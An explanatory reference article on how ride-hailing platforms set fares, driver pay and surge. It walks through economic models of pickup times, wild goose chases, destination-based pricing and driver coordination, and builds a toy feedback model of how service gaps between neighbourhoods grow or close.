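# Feedback between algorithmic fares, driver supply and demand in ride-hailing, and how unequal fares become unequal service

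## How a ride-hailing platform sets fares, places drivers and forecasts demand

In ride-hailing, a passenger orders a car through a phone app and a nearby driver accepts the trip. The company that runs the app, such as Uber, Lyft or China's DiDi, is called the platform. It quotes the fare, decides which drivers to offer the trip to, and pays the driver. Those three companies arranged more than 28 billion trips in 2024, including deliveries, according to *Ride-hailing and Urban Transportation* (Hall, 2026), a survey of the economic research. In the United States, ride-hailing made up only 0.4% of the trips people took in 2022, but that was nearly eight times the share of taxis and limousines.

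A taxi meter typically applies one published rate across a whole city, while a ride-hailing platform computes each fare by algorithm, so fares change by street and by minute. Fares affect how many people ask for a car and where drivers choose to wait. Drivers' positions affect how long the next passenger waits, and the platform forecasts future demand from past trips. So a neighbourhood can have few trips this month partly because it had few cars last month. The gap between that neighbourhood and a better-served one can then widen or close, depending on how strongly each step affects the next.

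### One request, from quote to pay

When a rider enters a destination, the app shows an upfront fare, a single price quoted before she requests the trip. Uber offers upfront fares on every US trip. Lyft riders also agree to the fare on the screen when they confirm. The per-mile and per-minute rates on Lyft's rate cards apply if the rider changes the route or destination on the way.

Uber's *Algorithmic Transparency Report* (2026), which covers the United States, lists estimated time and distance, demand patterns and expected traffic among the inputs to Uber's price, with tolls, taxes and fees added on top. According to Uber's *Rider price and driver fare*, route and time of day have also counted since 2017, so two trips of equal length can cost different amounts because they start or end in different places. Lyft uses similar inputs. In *Let's Talk About Lyft Pricing*, Patil (2026), the executive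 in charge of Lyft's marketplace, names the trip's distance, duration, origin and destination, the number of drivers near the pickup, current demand and the time of day. Patil adds that when several people check the price of one route at once, the algorithm counts the checks as extra demand and the price changes.

Uber and Lyft both deny personalised pricing, which means using data about customers to quote them different prices for the same trip. Both also say race is not an input. However, Uber may use a rider's recent activity to decide on a discount, for instance for someone who has not ridden in a while, and Lyft does much the same. Two neighbours can therefore see the same base fare and pay different amounts, which is personalised pricing if the discount counts as part of the price. Since November 2025, New York has required businesses to disclose when they set prices with a customer's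 personal data. Proskauer's *Your Data, Your Price*, a law firm's guide to that statute, separates the practice from ordinary dynamic pricing, which follows market conditions. A House committee has questioned both companies about their use of consumer data, according to a document from Senator Lee's office, and Consumer Reports (2026) got different quotes when volunteers priced the same routes at about the same time.

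When a rider accepts the price and requests a car, Uber's matching algorithm considers the drivers online in the area. It gives most weight to location, measured as predicted travel time because one-way streets can make the closest car slower to arrive. It optimises over all open requests together, so the rider may get a car that is not the nearest if the pairing cuts waits overall or raises the driver's chance of another request after drop-off. When cars are scarce, considering the driver's next request could count against trips that end where requests are rare, but Uber doesn't publish the weights needed to check this. The driver can decline the request. The pickup time is the time from a driver's acceptance until the car reaches the rider.

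The driver's offer shows an amount of pay, and that amount no longer follows from minutes and miles. The Markup's *Secretive Algorithm Will Now Determine Uber Driver Pay in Many Cities* (2022) described the switch in several large US cities in March of that year; San Francisco Public Press dates the first rollout to July. Uber confusingly calls the driver's amount an "Upfront Fare" as well. Lyft's term, upfront pay, is clearer. Uber's *Upfront Fares, explained* groups the inputs under three headings:

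- the trip itself: its estimated length and duration, and the pickup and drop-off points
- real-time demand: surge pricing, how busy both ends of the trip are, traffic, and the driver's chance of getting another trip quickly
- historic data: which areas have high or low demand and earnings, and at what times

Upfront pay can be higher or lower than fixed rates would give. Uber says it aims to make every offer as good as the ones the driver misses. That suggests it pays extra for a trip into a quiet district, to make up for the empty drive back, but nobody outside the company can check this without the formula. Lyft's upfront pay has similar inputs, including how busy the destination is. According to Lyft's *Earnings you can count on*, the company does not offer upfront pay in Washington state, New York City or Portland, where drivers earn set rates per minute and mile.

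The rider's fare and the driver's pay are now two separate prices. Lyft links them loosely. After insurance, taxes and government charges, it divides what passengers pay between the driver and its own fee, and if a driver's weekly earnings fall below 70% of that remainder, it pays the difference. Patil puts Lyft's average fee at about 14% of what passengers pay. Uber's link is looser. In *Find out about improvements to Surge*, a notice to drivers in Egypt, Uber says that on some trips the driver earns extra while the rider pays the usual fare, and on others the rider pays more while the driver's earnings stay the same. The two prices can also move apart across a whole business. In *搭Uber要變貴了！執行長證實將減少乘客優惠補貼司機*, 顏 (2026) reported for the Taiwanese outlet NOWnews that Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, confirmed in November 2026 that the company would cut rider discounts to fund driver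 incentives during a driver shortage.

A higher fare discourages riders even if the platform keeps the whole increase, but it attracts drivers only to the extent that it raises their pay.

Drivers have objected to the new system in public and in court. San Francisco Public Press reports that some drivers compared phones side by side and found the same ride offered at different rates. Uber denies that it personalises or manipulates pay. *Uber faces collective action over dynamic pay* (Richardson, 2026) describes a case that Worker Info Exchange International, a drivers' rights group, has filed at the Amsterdam District Court for drivers in seven European countries. The claims, which remain unproven, concern both pay and the allocation of work, and include an alleged average loss of £5,300 a year since 2021 for affected UK drivers.

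### Surge areas, zone bonuses and idle cars

Surge pricing raises fares in an area while requests there are high relative to available drivers. Uber adjusts prices within "hyperlocal" areas using both current and forecast demand, so fares can rise because of predicted requests as well as actual ones. According to Uber's *How surge pricing works*, one neighbourhood may surge while others do not, and the driver's map colours surging areas from light orange to dark red. Surge pricing is meant to lead some riders to wait for a lower price and some drivers to head for the surging area or stay online longer.

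A surge can be a multiplier or a fixed sum. A multiplier of 1.5 adds $5 to a $10 trip and $20 to a $40 trip, whereas a fixed surge of $6 adds $6 to either. Multipliers were long the standard. *Driver Surge Pricing*, a paper in an operations research journal, sets out the theory behind the fixed-sum version that Uber introduced for drivers. Under the Egyptian notice, a driver who reaches the coloured area gets the surge amount on the next trip, wherever the pickup is.

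A zone bonus works the same way but need not change the rider's fare. Under Lyft's *Earn More When It's Busy With Bonus Zones* (2021) scheme, a driver who entered a marked zone unlocked a stated amount for the next ride. Lyft now offers Turbo, which adds 10–40% per ride in zones and hours announced in advance, and Flash Turbo, which appears on the map in real time. A bonus that the platform funds itself can attract cars to an area without discouraging riders there, as a surge fare does.

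Both are meant to influence repositioning, the movement of idle cars towards places where requests are likely. Researchers often call it rebalancing, and many of their models assume that a central operator sends each car where it is needed. An operator of driverless taxis can do that, but Uber and Lyft mostly have to persuade drivers with money and maps. According to Uber, its earnings heatmap highlights where and when it expects demand to be higher, and the average earnings displayed come from drivers who took trips in the city over the last four weeks, at similar times and in similar areas. The figure for a district where few drivers went during those weeks is therefore based on few trips.

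### The loop and its two speeds

Put together, these practices form a loop of four links.

1. The request link: fares and waits affect how many people request a car.
2. The driver link: fares, pay and forecasts affect where drivers go.
3. The service link: drivers' positions affect waits and, through surge pricing, fares.
4. The forecast link: past trips feed the next forecast.

The companies' documents show that the platforms have built systems for all four links. The documents do not measure how strong any link is, and they leave out the formulas.

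The links operate on two timescales. One is the within-day loop, which runs over minutes and hours. When a concert ends, for example, requests exceed the available cars and fares rise. Some riders then delay their trips, some drivers come to the area, and fares fall again. The same people are using the app throughout. Here the feedback corrects a shortage, but it may not do so in a district that drivers avoid.

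The long-run loop takes weeks or months and changes who uses the platform. Guo, Xu and colleagues (2024) sketch it for New York in *Fairness-Enhancing Vehicle Rebalancing in the Ride-hailing System*. Poorer areas such as the Bronx and upper Manhattan have lower ride-hailing demand, so a platform that moves idle cars towards high demand takes them away from those areas. Service there gets worse, residents use the app less, and demand falls further. Guo and colleagues offer this spiral as the reason to build a fairer algorithm but do not measure it, so it is best read as a hypothesis. They do not say how far demand would fall, which depends on the loop gain, the share of a relative gap between two areas that passes from one cycle to the next. The gap settles if the loop gain is below 1 and keeps growing if it is above 1.

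### Demand that never reaches the records

The long-run feedback loop works partly through missing data. Service quality covers pickup and waiting times, the chance of getting a car, and the chance that the driver cancels. When it is poor, some trips that people wanted never happen, so they are missing from the trip data.

A district's latent demand is the number of people who would request a ride if cars were as available and fares as low as elsewhere in the city. In a hypothetical district, that number is 100 on a Friday evening. Of these people, 25 gave up on the app months ago, and 15 open it, look at the fare or the wait, and close it. The other 60 request a car, but only 45 complete a trip, because 15 find no driver or lose one to a cancellation. Observed demand is what the platform or a city records, which is 60 if the record counts requests and 45 if it counts completed trips. Censored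 demand is the rest, 40 people on the first count and 55 on the second.

A platform that logs price checks, as Lyft's algorithm evidently does, has some record of the 15 people who looked and left, but none of the 25 who no longer look. If the platform forecasts next Friday's demand from completed trips, it predicts 45, sends cars for 45, and 45 trips take place. The measured forecast error is zero, so an engineer checking it would find nothing to fix.

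### Disparity, disparate impact and driver discrimination

A disparity is a measured difference in fares or service between groups or neighbourhoods, whatever its cause. Longer pickup times in one district than in another are a disparity even if the only cause is that drivers must cross a river with one bridge.

Disparate impact is a narrower term for when a rule that doesn't refer to a group still produces worse results for that group. Computer scientists, including Guo and colleagues, contrast it with disparate treatment, which concerns whether people receive the same treatment in the first place. Driver discrimination is a form of disparate treatment in which a driver treats a rider worse because of race, sex or another personal trait, for example by cancelling after seeing the rider's name.

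A fare rule that does not use race can still produce different average fares for Black and white riders, as an invented example shows. Suppose every five-mile trip costs $15, multiplied by the ratio of requests to idle cars whenever that ratio exceeds 1. Northside has 20 requests and 25 idle cars, so its riders pay $15. Southside has 10 requests and 8 idle cars, so the ratio is 1.25 and its riders pay $18.75. If four of the Northside riders and eight of the Southside riders are Black, and the other 18 riders are white, the average quote is $17.50 for Black riders and $15.42 for white riders. Any two people who request a trip from the same corner at the same moment get the same price, but the averages differ because a larger share of the Black riders are in Southside, which has fewer idle cars per request.

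The arithmetic doesn't explain why Southside had only eight cars. Drivers may have finished their last trips elsewhere or followed the heatmap north. Or some may avoid Southside because of who lives there, in which case their discrimination affects the fare even though nothing in the formula refers to it.

A shortage of cars does not always raise the price either. If Southside has two requests and two idle cars scattered over a wide area, the ratio of requests to cars is 1 and the fare is the standard $15, but each rider waits 15 minutes. A comparison of fares alone would show the two neighbourhoods as equal.

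## Models of a single day: why some areas wait longer

A district can have long waits even if every driver treats every rider alike and the fare formula ignores who lives there. This is partly because the nearest idle car is usually far away when there are few of them, as with the two cars scattered across Southside. Economists and operations researchers have modeled the effects of this over a single morning or evening, as riders, drivers and fares react to one another. Their models cover only the within-day loop, so in them a rider who gives up today is no less likely to open the app next month.

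### The distance to the nearest idle car

If idle cars stand at random points in a city, with an average of I cars per square kilometre, a circle of radius x kilometres around a rider contains πIx² idle cars on average, and the chance that it contains none is exp(−πIx²). *Surge Pricing Solves the Wild Goose Chase* (Castillo and Weyl, 2016) uses this formula to describe how far away the nearest car is likely to be. The average distance is 1/(2√I) kilometres, so the nearest car is 250 metres away on average with four idle cars per square kilometre, and 500 metres away with one. Under this square-root law of pickup distance, an area with a quarter as many idle cars per square kilometre has twice the average pickup distance, even if there is no bias anywhere.

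Pickup time rises a little more slowly than distance, because a car on a short pickup often has to go round the block, while a car on a long one can use faster streets. The curve Castillo and Weyl fitted to pickups in Manhattan implies that pickup time rises by a factor of between 1.4 and 2 when the number of idle cars falls to a quarter. *Price Cycles in Ridesharing Platforms* (Yu, Ma and Wierman, 2022) uses a range for real markets equivalent to 1.6 to 2.

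A quiet area therefore needs as many idle cars as a busy area of the same size to offer the same waits. If it has a quarter of the requests, there is four times as much idle driver time per trip, and riders, drivers or the platform must pay for it.

### Wild goose chases

A shortage of idle cars can also reduce the number of trips that drivers complete. A working car is idle, on its way to a pickup, or carrying a rider. Say that a market has L cars, of which I are idle, that a pickup takes T minutes and a trip t minutes, and that drivers complete Q trips a minute. At any moment TQ cars are on their way to riders and tQ cars are carrying them, so

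L = I + TQ + tQ, which gives Q = (L − I) / (t + T).

*Surge Pricing Solves the Wild Goose Chase* (Castillo, Knoepfle and Weyl, 2017), a fuller version of the 2016 paper, builds its model on this count. The count for street taxis has no TQ term, because a passenger who hails a passing taxi gets in immediately.

A hypothetical market with 100 cars and 15-minute trips shows why the term matters. Its pickup time is 30/√I minutes, following the square-root law.

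| Idle cars | Pickup time (minutes) | Cars driving to a pickup | Cars carrying a rider | Trips per minute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 15 | 48 | 48 | 3.2 |
| 15 | 7.7 | 29 | 56 | 3.7 |
| 36 | 5 | 16 | 48 | 3.2 |
| 64 | 3.75 | 7 | 29 | 1.9 |

With 64 idle cars, most of the fleet is standing still. With 4, nearly every car is busy, but half of the busy ones are driving empty to distant riders. The market can serve 3.2 trips a minute either with 4 idle cars and 15-minute pickups or with 36 idle cars and 5-minute pickups. Castillo and colleagues call the long-pickup outcome a wild goose chase. The economist Richard Arnott had noticed it in a 1996 paper on taxi dispatch, but set it aside because he was looking for the best way to run the system and this outcome was clearly worse.

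The outcome the market reaches depends on demand. Suppose that at the standard fare riders would make 6.2 requests a minute if cars came immediately, and each minute of pickup time reduces that by 0.2. With 15-minute pickups, they make 3.2 requests a minute, which is what the cars can serve, so the market stays there. It can't stay at 5-minute pickups, because riders would then make 5.2 requests a minute, more than the cars can serve. If the platform immediately sent the nearest idle car to every request, the number of idle cars would fall and pickups would take longer until enough riders gave up.

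Now a surge raises the fare enough to deter another 2 requests a minute. At first, requests drop from 3.2 to 1.2 a minute while cars still finish 3.2 trips a minute, so about two more cars fall idle every minute. Pickups shorten, some riders come back, and the market settles at 36 idle cars and 5-minute pickups, with 3.2 requests a minute again. The 100 cars now carry as many people as before and reach each of them ten minutes sooner. A surge half as strong, deterring only 1 request a minute, would raise trips to about 3.7 a minute, with pickups of a little over 7 minutes.

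But a long wait turns away riders in a hurry, while a high fare turns away those with less to spend. Castillo and colleagues assume that riders' willingness to pay follows the shape of the US income distribution and is unrelated to their willingness to wait. They acknowledge that a chase may slightly benefit some riders who can barely afford the trip but don't mind waiting. Welfare, which they measure as the value of trips to riders minus drivers' costs, is still much lower in a chase.

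Drivers can make the chase worse by leaving. In the model, the number of drivers at work depends on average hourly earnings, and drivers look no further ahead than that. Suppose 20 of the 100 drivers in the long-pickup market go home. Pickups lengthen to about 20 minutes and trips drop to 2.2 a minute. Each of the remaining 80 drivers completes 1.7 trips an hour instead of 1.9, so more of them have a reason to leave. Castillo and colleagues prove that a high enough fare always ends a chase, and that raising the fare during one increases both trips and drivers. In their model, fitted to an average hour of Uber's business in Manhattan, a fare 30% below the best one cut welfare by 41%, compared with less than 4% for a fare 30% above it.

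### What Uber's Manhattan records show

The same paper tests the theory on Uber's records for Manhattan from December 2016 to February 2017. Knoepfle, a co-author, worked for Uber. In the theory, a chase begins when the ratio of idle cars to cars on their way to a pickup falls below a threshold, which the paper puts between a quarter and a half. In the invented market the threshold is a half, and the ratio is 0.08 with 4 idle cars and 2.25 with 36. In Manhattan the ratio was below a half in 11.4% of half-hour periods and below a quarter in 1.4%.

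As the ratio fell towards a half, estimated pickup times rose steeply, riders cancelled more often, and more people opened the app to find no car nearby. The paper points out that some of this would happen under almost any theory, because few idle cars mean long pickups. The better evidence is that service worsened abruptly close to the predicted threshold. Uber's surge multiplier rose most strongly only below a ratio of about 0.3, and the paper suggests that it should have reacted earlier.

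Chases were clearest when few drivers were working, which the paper attributes to Uber having less data from those hours to tune its surge algorithm. A quiet district could have the same difficulty, but the study pooled data from all of Manhattan, so its results cannot confirm this. The evidence covers the request and service links for the borough as a whole. The model also does not represent location, unlike the one Castillo (2025) uses in *Who Benefits from Surge Pricing?* to estimate who gains from surge pricing.

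A platform can also avoid chases without surge pricing. It could charge a constant high fare, but in the Manhattan calibration the best single fare for the whole week was at the 92nd percentile of the fares that a surging platform would charge, so riders would pay close to peak prices on a quiet morning. It could also refuse to send cars beyond a certain distance, or keep riders in a queue until a car comes free nearby. Castillo, Knoepfle and Weyl (2025), in *Matching and Pricing in Ride Hailing*, the published version of the paper, find that some changes to matching also prevent chases but that surge pricing performs better. Xu and Yan (2025), in *Dispatching and Pricing in Two-Sided Spatial Queues*, choose the fare and the moment of dispatch together, so the platform sometimes holds cars idle while riders wait for a closer match. Their model has a fleet of fixed size, like a fleet of robotaxis,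 and drivers make no decisions, so driver foresight plays no role.

A distance limit would affect areas unequally. Where idle cars are close together, one is nearly always within range, but in a sparsely served district, many riders who would otherwise have had a long wait would get no car.

### The same fare in a thinner area

Castillo and colleagues model one uniform area at a time, but their count of cars also shows why drivers might leave a thin area for a dense one. If a second district of the same size, with the same roads and 15-minute trips, has only 25 cars, a quarter of the earlier fleet, they complete at most 0.7 trips a minute, with pickups taking nearly 14 minutes. The 100 cars in the first district complete at most 3.7 trips a minute, with pickups taking just under 8 minutes. That is 1.7 trips an hour for each driver in the thin district and 2.2 in the dense one.

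If every trip pays the same, a driver in the thin district earns a quarter less per hour. Some drivers will move, and those who stay will have even longer pickups. To keep drivers there, the platform would have to pay about a third more per trip. If it passes that increase on to riders, the people who wait longest also pay most, even though no one has treated them differently because of who they are.

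Economists call this an economy of density, since doubling both cars and riders more than doubles what the market can do. It also explains Arnott's main result, which Castillo and colleagues reproduce, that the most efficient service needs a subsidy. Each additional driver shortens the wait for every rider nearby, but the fares from that driver's own trips don't fully compensate the driver for this benefit. The theory supports a subsidy wherever extra cars shorten waits, but it doesn't settle how a city or platform should divide the subsidy between districts.

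### Fares that ignore the destination

A driver's hourly earnings also depend on where each trip ends. Under surge pricing by origin, two trips of the same length from the same corner cost the same, even if one ends where the next request comes within a minute and the other ends in a suburb from which the driver returns empty. *Spatio-Temporal Pricing for Ridesharing Platforms* (Ma, Fang and Parkes, 2018) argues that this leads drivers to decline trips to quiet suburbs, so even riders willing to pay a high fare cannot rely on getting a car. Many platforms hid the destination until pickup, but experienced drivers phoned riders to ask and cancelled the trips they didn't want. Fines for cancelling don't solve the problem, because drivers can go offline or avoid the area.

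Timing causes the same problem. In one of the paper's examples, few people near the stadium want a car ten minutes before the Super Bowl ends. A platform that considers only current conditions sends a driver away on a trip that nets her at most $5. If she refuses and waits for the crowd, she nets $25, and total welfare also rises because she is there when riders need her most.

Ma and colleagues set fares by origin, destination and time together, which they call spatio-temporal pricing. If demand is about to jump at the stadium, trips leaving it already cost more, and a trip to a place with poor prospects pays the driver enough to make up for them. They prove that drivers then have no reason to refuse a trip as long as the other drivers accept theirs. The proof assumes that the platform and the drivers know all supply and demand for the planning period, which might be half an hour, and that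 drivers plan to the end of it. It also assumes that drivers have no preferences about places or passengers, so the model excludes driver discrimination.

No platform knows demand that well. Yu and Ma (2023), in *Iterative Network Pricing for Ridesharing Platforms*, therefore look for a way to reach similar fares by adjusting them week by week. At the best outcome, each fare has this form:

fare = driver's cost + trip time × a citywide rate + value of a driver at the origin − value of a driver at the destination

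The value of a driver at a place is the welfare that one more driver there would add. Yu and Ma illustrate the formula with an invented morning rush. Every minute, 10 people want to go from a residential area to downtown, 20 want to travel within downtown, and nobody wants a ride to the residential area. Trips between the areas take 20 minutes and trips within downtown take 10. There are 240 drivers, whose costs are set at zero.

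| | Fares by origin only | Fares by origin and destination |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Residential area to downtown | $92.10, 1 rider a minute | $36.65, 4 riders a minute |
| Within downtown | free, 20 riders a minute | $9.16, 8 riders a minute |
| Drivers' earnings per minute | $2.30 looping between the areas, nothing within downtown | $0.92 on either route |
| Welfare per minute | $332 | $460 |

When fares depend only on origin, downtown fills with cars, because every trip from the residential area ends there. The surplus pushes the downtown fare to zero, and drivers spend the rush hour on short trips that some passengers barely value. Few cars go back to the residential area, so the fare there rises until nine out of ten people give up on getting a ride. Origin-based pricing reaches only 72% of the best possible welfare.

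The formula adds $18.33 to the fare for the trip downtown, because a driver is worth that much more in the residential area. That fare still falls by more than half, because more cars now return empty to the residential area and ease its local shortage. The platform serves 12 riders a minute instead of 21, but welfare rises because the eight remaining downtown trips and the three extra trips from the residential area are worth more to their riders than the twelve lost trips were. Someone who judged the fares by the number of rides, or who cared most about downtown riders with little money, might prefer the origin-based fares.

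### Chicago's morning rush

Chicago has a similar imbalance. During the weekday morning rush in the first nine weeks of 2020, more than 4,000 ride-hailing trips an hour ended in the Loop, the city's downtown, while just over 1,000 began there. In Lake View, a residential neighbourhood on the North Side, more than 1,000 trips an hour began and about 300 ended.

Yu and Ma simulated a Wednesday from 7 to 8 a.m. across Chicago's 77 community areas. When fares depended only on where a trip started, drivers could net over $120 an hour on trips from North Side neighbourhoods but received about $5 an hour, before costs, on trips from downtown. The simulated platform then adjusts the fare difference between destinations in steps. In the simplest case, it adds a dollar to trips ending downtown, lets surge pricing balance each area for a week, checks whether drivers' earnings still differ between areas,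 and changes the fare again. The platform needs to know how riders respond near the current price, but not how they would respond to a fare it has never charged.

Welfare rose from 82.0% of the maximum to 99.8% within 13 updates. Fares from one neighbourhood short of cars fell for a trip to the Loop and for an equally long trip to Lake View, and more riders took each. In a second simulation, market conditions changed each week from the start of 2019 to the end of 2020. The method kept welfare above 95% of the maximum in most weeks and above 90% after the pandemic shutdown.

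These figures come from a model of Chicago, not an experiment there. The simulation covers the request, driver and service links, but its drivers always follow the platform's instructions, including to relocate empty. They need no foresight and cannot refuse a trip. Yu and Ma matched the model's demand to trips in the city's records, which leave out censored demand, so the estimated gain for a poorly served area may be too low. The welfare measure weights each trip by what the rider would pay for it, which favours richer areas.

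### A higher fare as pay for the trip back

On an ordinary evening, a driver might be worth $10 more in the centre than in a quiet district, where the next request may be half an hour away. Under the formula, a trip from the centre to the district then costs $10 more than its length would suggest. The extra $10 is efficient because it compensates the driver for poor prospects after the drop-off. Without it, drivers have reason to decline these trips, and the district's residents may find it hard to get home. A higher fare on trips to a poor neighbourhood is therefore not proof by itself that drivers or the platform discriminate.

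A trip from the district to the centre costs $10 less, so a resident who goes out and comes back under the same conditions pays no more in total than she would without the adjustments. A study would find the district cheap if it compared fares only by pickup area, and expensive if it compared them only by drop-off area. The discount on the way out and the surcharge on the way back cancel only if conditions stay the same. A commuter from Lake View travels towards the Loop in the morning, when drivers are worth more in Lake View. If the flow reverses in the evening, she travels home when drivers are worth more in the Loop, and she pays extra both ways.

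This defence of higher fares works only if the driver receives the extra money. In Yu and Ma's model the rider's payment goes to the driver, but Uber now sets the fare and the driver's pay separately, so a high fare to a quiet district might not mean higher pay for the driver. Uber does say that it considers the driver's chance of a quick next trip when it sets the offer.

The formula also takes the driver's poor prospects as given. They may be poor because few people live in the district, or because drivers avoid it and its residents have stopped requesting rides. The efficient fare for tonight is the same in both cases, but in the second, part of the charge results from earlier bad service, and charging it could reduce demand further.

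### Drivers who go offline together

In the models so far, fares settle at some level, but they may not if drivers can influence them. In 2019 the Washington television station WJLA reported that Uber and Lyft drivers at Reagan National Airport were switching off their apps together for a minute or two, several times a night. The platform registered a shortage and raised the fare, and the drivers came back online to collect it.

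Schröder, Storch and colleagues (2020), in *Anomalous supply shortages from dynamic pricing in on-demand mobility*, reduce this to a game between two drivers. On average, between one and two customers want a car. If one driver goes offline, the fare rises and the other driver is certain to get a customer at the higher price. The offline driver then comes back online and competes for any remaining customers. If both go offline, the fare rises further and they share the customers equally when they return.

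This example uses an illustrative standard fare of $10 and a surge of up to $30. If customers accept any fare, the game's payoff rule gives the following average earnings.

| Average number of customers | Both stay online | One goes offline | Both go offline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.2 | $6 each | $3 for the offline driver, $15 for the other | $24 each |
| 1.5 | $7.50 each | $10 for the offline driver, $20 for the other | $30 each |

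With 1.5 customers, going offline earns a driver more whatever the other driver does. With 1.2, it earns more only if the other driver also goes offline, so each has to trust the other. At a smaller maximum surge, a driver may gain by staying online even when the other has logged off, so cooperation breaks down. If riders drop out as the fare rises, the range in which drivers gain from a shortage narrows. The two drivers need to know little more than the demand and how the fare will react over the next few minutes.

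Schröder and colleagues also simulated 160 drivers and a steady two requests a minute. During commuting hours, trips took longer and the fare surged without anyone logging off. At other times, the drivers produced short, repeated surges similar to those at Reagan National. Because the simulated drivers followed the best strategy for the group, the result shows that coordination could produce such a pattern, but not how often real drivers coordinate.

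For evidence outside the model, the researchers collected about 28 million Uber price estimates on 137 routes in 59 urban areas over nearly four weeks in May and June 2019. At Reagan National, evening surges showed no apparent relation to the number of seats on arriving flights, a rough measure of demand. The researchers then looked for places where fares jumped as often and as sharply, and found similar patterns in Warsaw, Montreal, Chicago, New York and Chennai. They consider deliberate shortages a likely cause but say the price patterns do not directly prove it. They could not see how many drivers were online. Most of the routes began at airports, convention centres or train stations, so the data are of little use for judging quiet residential districts.

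Even where drivers coordinate, they may end up worse off. Yu and colleagues model a single region, such as a city centre when the bars close, in which the platform changes its fare gradually. All the drivers go offline when the fare drops below a certain level and return when it reaches a higher one. Their return pushes the fare down, and the cycle starts again. Yu and colleagues prove that this can be a Nash equilibrium, meaning no single driver would gain by behaving differently.

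If the region has enough drivers and riders, though, drivers earn less in total than they would with a steady fare. Some collect a high fare, but many take trips at low fares later in the cycle, and the total cost of drivers' waiting rises. Riders who travel may pay less on average, while those who request a car when the drivers are offline may get none at any price. The drivers in this model have the most foresight of any described here, because they know demand, the platform's pricing rule and how many other drivers are offline, and plan accordingly.

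Yu and colleagues propose a minimum fare to make waiting offline for a better price less appealing. Their rule of thumb is to set it at the level where twice as many people would request a car as at the best steady fare. Schröder and colleagues warn against capping surge. They argue that if riders are very sensitive to price, a cap could encourage drivers to create shortages deliberately, because they would lose fewer customers by doing so.

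## Models of repeated cycles: when a gap between areas grows or closes

Single-day models assume that a rider who gives up tonight is back tomorrow, and that the platform never has to forecast from its own records. Over several weeks, some riders stop opening the app, drivers learn in which districts they earn money, and each forecast builds on trips that earlier forecasts helped to produce. The gap in the number of cars between two neighbourhoods may therefore shrink or grow from one week to the next. A small model, made for this reference and not based on data, illustrates which quantities determine whether it shrinks or grows.

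### Two areas and one exponent

Take two areas, A and B, of the same size and with the same latent demand. Let ρ be the number of cars in A divided by the number in B. The model has two assumptions:

- The trips that drivers complete in an area rise with the number of cars there to the power β. With β at 0.5, four times as many cars complete twice as many trips.
- Next week's cars follow this week's trips. The platform forecasts from completed trips, and drivers spread themselves in proportion to the forecast.

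If A has ρ times as many cars as B, it has ρ^β times as many trips, and so next week it has ρ^β times as many cars:

ρ next week = (ρ this week)^β

Suppose A starts with 20% more cars. With β at 0.5, its lead shrinks to 9.5% after a week, 4.7% after two and 2.3% after three. With β at exactly 1, A keeps its 20% lead for ever. With β at 1.2, the lead is 24% after one week and 30% after two, and after ten weeks A has three times as many cars as B. So β is the loop gain of this simple version, the share of a relative gap that passes from one cycle to the next. (Strictly, it is the share of the gap's logarithm, which is nearly the same thing when the gap is small.)

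The size of β depends on how scarce cars are. In an area full of idle cars, one more hardly changes the number of trips, and β is close to 0. Where every car finds a rider immediately, trips rise in proportion to cars and β is 1. Economies of density can push β above 1. In the hypothetical districts from the earlier pickup-time example, 100 cars could complete 3.7 trips a minute and 25 cars only 0.7. Four times the cars therefore completed 5.3 times the trips, which gives a β of about 1.2. This assumes that riders want every trip the cars can make. In practice A would eventually run short of riders, its extra cars would stand idle, and β would fall below 1. A runaway gap would therefore probably stop growing before B lost all its cars, but a model with a constant β can't show where.

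### What fares add

Now suppose fares react to the shortage, with surge pricing keeping the ratio of fares in A to fares in B at ρ^(−γ). With γ at 0.5, an area with 10% more cars has fares about 5% lower, and with γ at 0 there is no surge. Riders take ε% more trips when the fare drops by 1%, and η% more drivers come when pay rises by 1%. For now, pay changes in proportion to the fare.

If A has more cars, its lower fares attract riders, which multiplies its lead in trips by ρ^(γε). Its lower pay also sends drivers to B, which multiplies its lead in cars by ρ^(−γη). Together with the original ρ^β, this makes the new ratio ρ^g, where the loop gain is

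g = β + γ(ε − η)

Higher surge fares in B therefore attract drivers but also discourage riders. With fewer riders, B records fewer trips, and fewer cars are sent there after the next forecast. Surge reduces the gap if drivers respond to pay more strongly than riders respond to fares. If drivers respond less strongly, surge makes the gap close more slowly, or widen if g rises above 1. When A has no spare cars, the formula somewhat overstates the effect of low fares, because new requests there would go unserved.

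The outcome then depends heavily on how much of a fare change reaches the driver. If ε is 0.5 and η is 1, surge works against B when pay rises by less than 0.5% for each 1% rise in the fare. On the trips in Uber's Egyptian notice where only the rider pays more, drivers don't respond to the fare, however strongly they would respond to higher pay. If the platform pays drivers a bonus instead, fares stay the same, so the ε term drops out and g is β − γη.

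Drivers can also respond too strongly. If g is negative, they overshoot, so B has more cars than A one week and fewer the next. These swings die down if g is above −1 and grow if it is below −1. They would take weeks, unlike the price cycles that drivers can create within an evening.

### A forecast that is always 10% too low

As long as g is between −1 and 1, a single disturbance fades away. A small error that recurs every cycle does not. Guo and colleagues warn that under-predicting demand in disadvantaged neighbourhoods sends too few vehicles there. Suppose the platform forecasts B 10% too low every time, while its forecast for A is right. Each cycle then divides the ratio by 0.9, and the gap settles where

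ρ = (1/0.9)^(1/(1−g))

The table gives A's lead in cars, starting from equal numbers. Throughout, ε is 0.5, β is 0.5 unless a row gives another value, and γ is 0.5 wherever surge or a bonus applies.

| Case | Loop gain g | After 1 cycle | After 4 | After 12 | Eventually |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bonus for drivers, same fares (η = 1) | 0 | 11% | 11% | 11% | 11% |
| Surge, pay follows the fare (η = 1) | 0.25 | 11% | 15% | 15% | 15% |
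| No surge | 0.5 | 11% | 22% | 23% | 23% |
| Surge, pay ignores the fare (η = 0) | 0.75 | 11% | 33% | 50% | 52% |
| No surge, β = 1 | 1 | 11% | 52% | 254% | no limit |

The forecasting error is the same in every row, but it gives A a lasting lead of about 15% when surge reaches drivers and about 52% when it doesn't. The eventual gap is also far more sensitive to g when g is already high. At g = 0.9, A would end up with almost three times as many cars as B.

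With β at 0.5 and no surge, B's trips keep coming in about 11% above the forecast relative to A's, and an ordinary accuracy check would find this error. With β at 1, where the gap in the table grows fastest, the check would miss the error because cars fall with the forecast and trips fall with the cars, so the forecast comes true every week.

Drivers have habits, and not all will follow a new forecast. If only a quarter of the adjustment happens each week, the gap takes longer to appear or close, but it settles at the same size and the threshold between closing and growing stays at g = 1.

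### What the model leaves out

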